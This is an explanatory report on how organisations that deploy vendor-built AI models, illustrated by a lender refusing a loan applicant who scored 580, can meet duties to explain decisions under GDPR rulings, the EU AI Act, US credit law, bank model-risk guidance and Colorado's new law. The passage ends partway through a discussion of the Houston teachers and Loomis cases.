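# Explaining AI systems bought from a vendor: what accountable deployment requires

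## What it means to explain a model someone else built

Many organisations now make decisions about people using AI models that they bought or rented from another company. They still have to account for those decisions, even though the decisions depend partly on a product they did not build and usually cannot look inside. Explaining such a system includes anything that helps them do this, such as reading the supplier's documentation, probing the model with test cases, negotiating a contract, and writing a refusal letter that the customer can use.

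Suppose a personal loan lender buys credit scores from one company. Some of the inputs to those scores come from payslips and bank statements that applicants upload. A language model from a second company extracts monthly income, length of employment and regular outgoings from these documents. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 600. An applicant who scored 580 writes to ask why. The lender's staff can see the score and the extracted figures, but not how either model produced its output.

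Many firms use AI systems they did not build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms listed and 53% of those that firms rated high in materiality, roughly the ones that matter most to the business. The high-materiality share was 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves.

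The vendor is the company that supplies a model or an AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority and is accountable for the result, and the affected person is whoever the decision is about. The lender is therefore a deployer with two vendors, and all the organisations whose models, data and services go into the 580 form an AI supply chain. EU law calls the vendor the "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts someone else's model to a particular use, so in its terms the lender is a "user" and the applicant is a "recipient".

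Interpretability, explainability and transparency are easily confused. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works from its structure or internal computation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of logistic regression in credit scoring. Such a model multiplies each input, such as yearly income or existing debt, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Someone with a little training can read the weights and see how much each input counts, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Explainability is broader. It is the degree to which someone can account for a system's behaviour to a given person for a given purpose, by any means. *Responsible AI in Business* (TRAIBER.NRW, 2026), a guide for German companies, defines transparency as documenting and disclosing the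 relevant facts about a system over its life, such as its purpose, limits, data and test results.

The label "interpretable" can mislead a buyer. A lender that buys a score computed by logistic regression, an interpretable kind of model, still cannot interpret it if the vendor keeps the weights secret. The word also may not mean what the buyer expects. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why, including what the output means to the user. A vendor could honestly promise interpretability in that sense and deliver a model whose workings nobody can follow.

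### What accountability adds

A lender could publish everything it knows about its scoring and still not be accountable for it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is any person or body that can demand this account, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences to distinguish accountability from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get people redress. Transparency is necessary for accountability, as NIST states, but it is not sufficient because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular.

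Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but the scheme applies fairly well to companies and their software. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) counts developers, deployers and users among the actors; courts, supervisors and auditors among the forums; and fines among the consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards the forum applies and the process by which it calls for an explanation. If any element is missing, the relation does not hold. A lender would fail that test if it had a complaints address but no lending policy against which to judge a refusal.

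It is less obvious whether the applicant herself belongs to the forum. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), being harmed by blameworthy action almost always entitles someone to demand explanations. But an applicant who does not know why the lender refused her cannot show that anyone was at fault, so the entitlement is of little use unless she has it before she can prove fault.

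The supply chain makes it harder to identify the actor. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while the firms that deploy the models know the use but may not know the limitations. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the result in hiring, where each party can claim compliance while the assembled system discriminates. The lender's two vendors could also claim compliance, and they may both be right. One can say that its score handled the income figure correctly, and the other that it sells a general tool for reading text and has never made a credit decision. Reed and colleagues would give every contributor a share of responsibility according to its knowledge and control, but they keep the regulated firm as the primary responsible actor. Here that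 firm is the lender, which has to answer the letter.

### Three questions in one "why"

The applicant may want to know how the score works in general, meaning which facts about people raise or lower it and by how much. Specialists call the answer a global explanation. She may want to know why her own score is 580, and they call that answer a local explanation. Or she may want to know why the lender relies on a purchased score to decide whether she gets a loan. The answer to that is a justification, and it concerns the lender's conduct more than the model's arithmetic.

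In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish justifying a model from explaining one of its decisions. They take justification to concern the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it might score. An explanation of one decision can instead support recourse, which means finding out what to do to get a different answer next time, or contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the organisation revoke the decision. Developers and decision-makers bear the burden of proving that the model is reliable, whereas a person contesting a single decision has to find the error.

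Górski goes further and argues that in consumer credit only a justification, grounded in legal and social norms, can fulfil the purpose of a right to explanation. Telling someone that her age contributed 40% towards a rejection does seem to give her no reason to accept the rejection. But if a justification is enough on its own, a lender could easily write one after the event, and a legally impeccable paragraph about affordability could have nothing to do with what produced the 580. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) proposes a more workable approach, in which the justification includes an explanation of what led to the decision.

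Without the vendor's help, the lender can go furthest with the justification, since it chose the vendor, set the cut-off at 600 and decided whether staff may override the score. It can also gather evidence that the score works by comparing past scores with what borrowers later repaid, which does not require opening the model. On the standard approach that Huang and Grote describe, reliability rests on this kind of track record. But the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a good record is weak evidence once the economy or the customers change. The record also cannot show whether the vendor trained the model to predict the right thing. Huang and Grote recall a case in which health costs served as a poor substitute for health needs. "Default" in a credit model could be a similarly poor substitute for the outcome the lender cares about, and only the vendor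 can say what it counted as a default.

The lender depends almost entirely on the vendor to explain how the model works in general. If the contract allows it, the lender can submit a few thousand invented applications and chart the results, but this shows how the model behaves without revealing how it produces those results.

The score of 580 falls in between. The lender has the applicant's file and can find out which changes to it would have raised or lowered the score. Methods of this kind produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates afterwards rather than reading it directly from the model. LIME, a popular method, builds a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, then explains the simpler model.

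Whether to believe an explanation depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what caused the output. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary of draft NIST principles, lists much the same requirement as "accuracy". A language model asked for its reasons, for example, will produce a plausible answer, but Reed and colleagues warn that this answer has no necessary connection with the truth.

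Explaining a decision is harder when two models run in sequence. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that when one system's output becomes another's input, different starting points can lead to the same value, so nobody can trace it back to a single source. Suppose the language model returns a monthly income of 1,900. The payslip may say 1,900, or it may say 2,400 and the model may have read the wrong line. The scoring model receives the same number either way. If the language model misread the payslip, an explanation that attributes the score to low income would correctly describe how the scoring model reached it but would be wrong about the applicant's income.

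*AI Supply Chains* (2025) treats the general problem mathematically, using the example of an employer who must explain a decision on an application that upstream services have already processed. Errors in the explanations compound along the chain. The final explanation is meaningful only if the chain is short and narrow, or if every upstream organisation explains its own part within an error limit that shrinks as the chain grows. The lender's chain has only two models, so compounding errors would probably be a smaller worry than a document vendor that supplies no explanation.

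### Who asks, and what for

Others are likely to ask about the 580 after the applicant does, and an answer that satisfies her may be useless to them.

- The affected person has to decide whether to challenge the refusal, change something and reapply, or give up. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) asks for plain, non-technical language that equips her to evaluate the outcome critically as a whole, and not just the algorithm's part in it.
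- The staff member using the system has to decide whether to go along with this output, and then defend that choice. The same guide makes the ability to give coherent and reasonable justifications the main goal of explanations for staff. It would help a loan officer to know that the income figure came from a blurred scan.
- The internal validator, who checks models before and during use, wants to know whether the score works for this lender's customers. That takes results over thousands of cases, and a story about one applicant hardly helps. In the British survey, Wraight reports, 54% of respondents named applying model risk management to vendor-supplied models as a difficulty, more than named any other problem of governance.
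- The regulator looks at whether the lender controls what it has bought, and whether its refusals fall into a pattern that no single applicant could see.
- The court has to decide whether this refusal was lawful, with an opponent present to pick at the lender's reasons. Giving a reason in law, as *The Case Against Explainability* puts it with the help of the legal scholar Schauer, typically means citing a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. "The score was 580" does not do that until the lender states its rule about scores and defends it.

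What the law requires the lender to tell each of them is a separate question from what they need. The answers can differ in detail, and the draft NIST principles in *Can AI Explain Itself?* accept that some audiences need a simple account that leaves out nuances. But the answers should agree in substance. If the letter to the applicant attributes the decision to her income, and the validator's file shows that her existing debts counted most against her, the lender will have to justify the discrepancy to any forum that sees both.

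### How much of the model the deployer can see

What a deployer can explain about a model depends on what the vendor lets it see. The most limited form is black-box access, which allows the deployer only to send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to crash-testing a car. With access to the weights, the numbers set during training, an examiner can also inspect every component of the model.

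| Level of access | For the credit score | For the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | "Accept" or "refuse" | The extracted text and figures |
| Outputs with scores or probabilities | The 580, or an estimated chance of default | The probability the model gave to each piece of text it produced |
| Documentation | What the model predicts, whose data the vendor used, test results | Document types and languages tested, known failures |
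| Weights | The full scoring formula | A copy of the model that the lender can run and examine |
| Training data and code | The past loans behind the formula, and the programs that prepared them | The training text, later training examples and programs |

The rows run roughly from less access to more, but a later row does not always include the earlier ones. Weights include the first two rows, because anyone who holds them can compute the outputs and the probabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) groups documentation with source code and training data as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model's inner workings. A lender with the weights and no documentation could reproduce every score and still not know what the vendor meant by "default". If it had documentation but could not query the model, it would have to rely on the vendor's account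 of how the product behaves. Documentation also varies greatly in quality, and a short summary sheet gives a buyer much less information than full records of training and testing.

The same work describes an intermediate option for vendors that refuse to hand over weights. With "de facto white-box" access, an outsider can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. For a validator, that may be nearly as good as having the weights.

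The lender has only a number from one vendor, text from the other, and whatever documents came with the purchase. Wraight reports that 81% of respondents in the British survey relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for their third-party systems, and that 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting more of them.

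## Working out who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

Several laws may entitle the applicant to an answer, and they differ on who must give it, what it must contain and how soon it must arrive. A refusal letter that satisfies American credit law could fall well short in Germany. Before replying, the lender can work through five questions in order.

1. Which decision is she asking about? The refusal is the obvious one, but European law may treat the calculation of her score as a decision too.
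2. Whom does the decision affect? Usually that means the applicant alone, though a joint borrower could have the same rights.
3. Which laws apply? This depends on where she lives, what the decision concerns, how much people took part in it and, because several of the rules are new, the date.
4. Who must answer her: the lender, a vendor or both?
5. What must the answer contain, and when is it due?

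### When the score is itself the decision

If the applicant lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives her extra protection against a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data.

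When a lender buys credit scores from another company, each can say that the other owes the applicant an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to order anything more, so OQ went to court.

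The CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. Its effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision.

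The CJEU also reasoned that, in practice, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand nothing from the agency, because the agency would not have decided anything. The lender might owe her an explanation, but the court observed that the lender generally does not have the information needed to give one.

A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 600 would find it hard to escape this reasoning. One that treats the score as one consideration among several has a better case, but a token human review will not help it. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), a lawyers' guide to the EU and British rules, reports that regulators count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The CJEU set no percentage for how often staff must depart from the score, but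 a lender can count how often its staff approve someone below the cut-off. If they do so once in two hundred cases, the lender will struggle to argue that its staff make the decisions.

The score vendor's role determines whether the applicant can also demand an answer from it. SCHUFA keeps records on people and scores them on its own account, which makes it a controller. Many software vendors only run a model on the lender's data under the lender's instructions, which makes the lender the sole controller. The lender needs to work out each vendor's role before a complaint arrives. In either case, the lender remains answerable for its own refusal, as Evans and colleagues stress.

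The document vendor's language model, by contrast, reads an income figure off a payslip and does not assess whether the applicant will repay, so the reading is probably not a decision in its own right under SCHUFA. But the reading is part of how the lender used the applicant's data, so the lender's explanation has to cover it.

### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order on trade secrecy grounds and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that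 it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. After losing, it told her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she would need, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert added a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The agency also appeared to have misinformed her, since what it sent her suggested very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

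The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, since CK could not usefully contest a decision or give her point of view on it without understanding the reasons for it.

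That is also why handing over an algorithm is not enough. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would tell most people why they failed, and the judges ruled out both as insufficiently concise and intelligible. But they also held that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining.

The word "actually" in the ruling in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not meet it, nor would a list of plausible reasons that did not determine the score. If what a company told someone differs from how it scored her, it has to explain the difference. The CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet to do this if the Vienna court confirmed such a mismatch.

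The judges suggested that a court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. But they left that assessment to the Vienna court, and they separately required that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press summary of the case, adds that she must understand how the company used them.

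A good answer for the applicant who scored 580 would therefore list the main facts behind her score, with their values and sources. She would learn that the lender's software read a monthly income of 1,900 from her payslip, and that her score fell mostly because this income was low compared with her outgoings. She might also learn that with an income of 2,300, and everything else unchanged, she would have passed 600. If her payslip shows 2,400, she will immediately see that the software misread it.

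Article 15 also gives her a general right of access to her personal data, so she can see the 1,900 figure without relying on Article 15(1)(h). The CJEU pointed to that general right as the way to check whether the data are correct. The lender should therefore keep the extracted figures together with the documents they came from. It normally has one month to respond to a request. It also has to tell applicants about automated decisions when it collects their data, before any refusal.

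The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, creates a second European right that has just become relevant to consumer lenders. It requires national laws to let consumers ask a creditor for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, and for a review of the decision. The directive requires those laws to apply from 20 November 2026. Its wording does not require the assessment to be solely automated, so a lender whose staff really make the decisions would still owe the explanation.

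### When the vendor claims a trade secret

Vendors often resist these requests by claiming trade secrecy, as both agencies did. Under the GDPR, access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but this does not justify refusing to provide any information at all. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

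If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court rather than decide for itself what to withhold. The authority or court weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant receives. A formula that would be useless to the applicant might be what an authority needs to check that the explanation is true.

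This is awkward for the lender, which cannot hand over information it never had. If the score vendor is a controller, the authority can request the information from it directly. If the vendor only processes data on the lender's behalf, the lender needs a contract that already requires the vendor to cooperate. Evans and colleagues also note that many questions remain about how the balancing will work in practice.

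### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, so most of its duties fall on the vendor, which it calls the "provider". The Act's strictest rules for products like the credit score apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

Three articles matter most to the lender. Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, information relevant to explaining its output. In 2025, Evans and colleagues considered it unclear exactly what that information had to include. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, keep the system's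 logs and tell people that a high-risk system is being used to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 lets the affected person obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

The credit score clearly belongs on the Annex III list. The language model is harder to place because its vendor sells it as a general tool, and the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider intends. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, sets out this definition. If the lender builds its own document reader around the model as part of its credit assessment, the lender could take on a provider's duties for that component. Evans and colleagues warn that the same could happen to any organisation that builds its own tools or significantly modifies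 someone else's. Some vendors may claim an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision, but it does not cover systems that profile individuals.

These articles take effect on different dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", postponed much of the regime in July 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027. Those sections include Articles 13 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows as unchanged. Article 113 contains these dates.

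Read literally, the dates give an applicant whom the lender refuses in January 2027 a right to an explanation, while the vendor still has no duty under Article 13 to help provide it. But the right may have no effect until December 2027, because Article 86 covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, has been postponed. A lender could argue that no such system legally exists yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The law firm Reed Smith's list of what began on 2 August 2026 includes transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content and the start of enforcement, but not Article 86.

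Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market, strengthens the lender's argument. As adopted in 2024, it applied the Act to "operators" of existing high-risk systems, including deployers, only if the systems' design changed significantly after a cut-off date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new cut-off for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, and every system in use today reached the market before then. If the exemption still covers the whole Act, Article 86 applies to no system until that date, and afterwards it would cover the lender's present score only if the vendor significantly changed its design. Orrick describes the exemption more narrowly, as one from the postponed high-risk requirements, and on that reading Article 86 could apply now. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

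This makes little difference for the refused loan, because Article 86(3) makes the AI Act's right to an explanation available only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation of a solely automated refusal, and the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. Article 86 adds most where a loan officer uses the score but makes a real decision, because it requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. Even then, the Consumer Credit Directive may already give loan applicants much of what Article 86 would. The safest course is to answer under the GDPR now and include each model's role and the main elements of the decision, which would also satisfy Article 86.

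### The same refusal in the United States

If the applicant lives in the United States, her main right to an explanation applies whether or not the decision was automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that refuses an application to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. The duty to explain stays with the creditor even if it bought the score from a vendor.

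Under Regulation B, a lender may not merely tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 580 and we require 600" is therefore legally insufficient, even if it is accurate. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal factor even if the applicant might find it puzzling. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

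The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The factors on which she fell furthest short become the reasons. This is easy with a scorecard that awards points for each factor, but impossible if the lender receives only a total score, such as 580. Scoring vendors therefore commonly send "reason codes", standard phrases that identify what lowered a score. The lender should find out how the vendor chooses them, because the lender is accountable for them.

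American law requires a more specific reason than the score, but the applicant can learn less about a misread payslip than she would under European law. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a standard reason in Regulation B's sample notice. She could receive it and never learn that the lender had recorded 1,900 instead of 2,400. If the score came from a consumer reporting agency or relied on its reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score it used, the key factors that lowered it and the agency's identity, and it lets her dispute errors in the agency's file. Disputing that file would not necessarily let her correct a figure that the lender's own document reader produced.

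The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that creditors cannot use a model so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so creditors must be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it added that creditors cannot just tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it does not reflect what happened.

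The circulars' current authority is less certain than the regulation's. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of both circulars before citing either. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B and would remain if the circulars were withdrawn, but lenders would lose the agency's clearest statement that a model's complexity does not change that duty.

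### What bank supervisors expect

To give an applicant accurate reasons, someone at the lender must understand the score well enough to check those reasons. Federal guidance on model risk describes this work for banks. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) with two other banking agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had set expectations since 2011.

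The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still applies its principles to vendor models. Sound practice includes understanding how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should keep comparing the model's outputs with borrowers' actual outcomes. If the vendor customises the model, the bank should document and justify the changes.

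The Federal Reserve says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance also gives applicants no rights. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank or a non-bank lender may still find it a useful checklist for questioning a vendor.

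The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The lender's statistical credit score is a model under SR 26-2, but the language model that supplies the score's income figure is not. The lender still cannot sensibly validate the score and ignore the language model, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. Under the guidance, banks' own risk management practices should determine the controls for tools outside its scope.

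### State laws from January 2027

Colorado has gone furthest in dividing the duty to explain between vendors and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), also called SB 26-189, replaced the state's broader 2024 AI law before that law took effect. From 1 January 2027 it covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, employment, housing and several other matters. Vendors must document intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and give instructions for use and human review. Deployers must notify people when they encounter the technology. After an adverse decision, a deployer has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The consumer can ask for their data, correct factual errors and request a meaningful human review.

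Those rights would serve the applicant with the misread payslip well, if the act covers her lender. It exempts specified entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, so a regulated lender should first check whether it is exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix any curable violation.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would require a deployer to state specifically the principal reasons for a refusal. If a risk score was among them, the deployer would also have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. The draft gives "credit score and length of employment" as an example of a sufficiently specific reason. A lender that copied this phrase into its letter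 might comply in Colorado and still fall short of Regulation B, which requires the lender to say what was wrong with the score.

The draft also covers what vendors owe their customers. A vendor should, where appropriate, tell deployers how to determine the primary factors behind an individual output. A company that builds its product on someone else's model would have to collect and pass on the original developer's documentation, which would help a lender that buys a document reader from such a company. A vendor that withholds a trade secret would have to cite its legal authority and supply enough information in another form. Unlike the CJEU, the draft does not require the secret to go to a court for balancing. It is also more lenient on deployers in one respect, because they have to name details such as the system's version and data sources only as far as the vendor provides them.

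The final wording may differ. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups objected to possible conflicts with existing law and the short time for compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw pointed out that this does not bind future enforcement.

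The starting date is also in some doubt. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had said only that the case might delay the new act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline, and a lender would be unwise to plan on a later one.

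California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, start on the same day but matter less to this lender than they may appear to. Zweifel-Keegan notes that many systems may fall outside the rules because of limits in the underlying law. That law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of a loan application.

### The duties side by side

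| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The lender; also the score vendor if it is a controller and the lender draws strongly on its score | Applicant, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form | In force; normally one month from the request |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender, under national law | Applicant, on request | Explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, and a review | From 20 November 2026 |
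| AI Act, Article 13 | The vendor, as "provider" | The lender | Instructions, capabilities, limits and help with interpreting the output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The lender | Applicant | Notice that the lender uses a high-risk system in decisions about her | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender | Applicant, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; effect before December 2027 unsettled |
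| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | Applicant | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | In force; generally 30 days from a completed application |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the lender used a consumer report | The lender | Applicant | Score used, key factors, agency's identity | In force |
| SR 26-2 (guidance, not a duty) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No right for the applicant | Validation and monitoring of vendor models, excluding generative and agentic AI | Since 17 April 2026 |
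| Colorado SB 26-189, vendor documents | The vendor | The lender | Intended uses, training data categories, limitations, instructions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, refusal notice | The lender, unless exempt | Applicant | The technology's role in plain language; principal reasons under the draft rules | 1 January 2027; 30 days from the decision |

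## Finding out what the deployer cannot see

How the lender should deal with the parts of its system it cannot see depends on why it cannot see them. If the score vendor is keeping its formula secret, the lender might get it by paying more or obtaining a court order. If the vendor does not know why its model behaves as it does, neither will help.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about risks that its suppliers have built into an AI system. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, it may not realise that it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together. The lender should also look for instructions that a supplier has added to a language model, and for unannounced changes to a model. Several of these causes can be present at once, but the lender can test for each.

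### Secrecy

To find out whether a vendor is withholding an answer to protect a secret, the lender can ask something the vendor must know, such as how late a payment has to be before it counts as a default, and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor then answers quickly, secrecy was the obstacle. A more demanding test is replication, in which an independent expert uses whatever access the vendor allows to recalculate fifty scores. If the results match the vendor's, that access is enough to check a score.

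Replication mattered a great deal in a dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. Software licensed from SAS, a private company, compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. Dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave each teacher an index score, and those below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

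The teachers' union and several teachers sued. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores, and that any teacher who tried to recalculate her own would fail. The teachers' expert, who saw far more of the code than a teacher could, also failed to recalculate the scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and that this could change everyone else's scores. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to check her own.

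In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers proceed with their main claim, that the district had denied them procedural due process. This is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before a public body takes away something protected, in this case a job under contract. The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because they no longer existed. A general guide to the scoring was not enough for the teachers, just as a description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough for the controllers.

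The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It said that if a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. It rejected the teachers' other claims, partly because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The district settled before the case reached a final verdict. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

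Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument in Wisconsin a year earlier. Prosecutors said he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a police officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the ratings when ruling out probation, and imposed two consecutive sentences with a total of six years of initial confinement.

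Northpointe would not disclose how it weighted the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Loomis had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check whether he had been.

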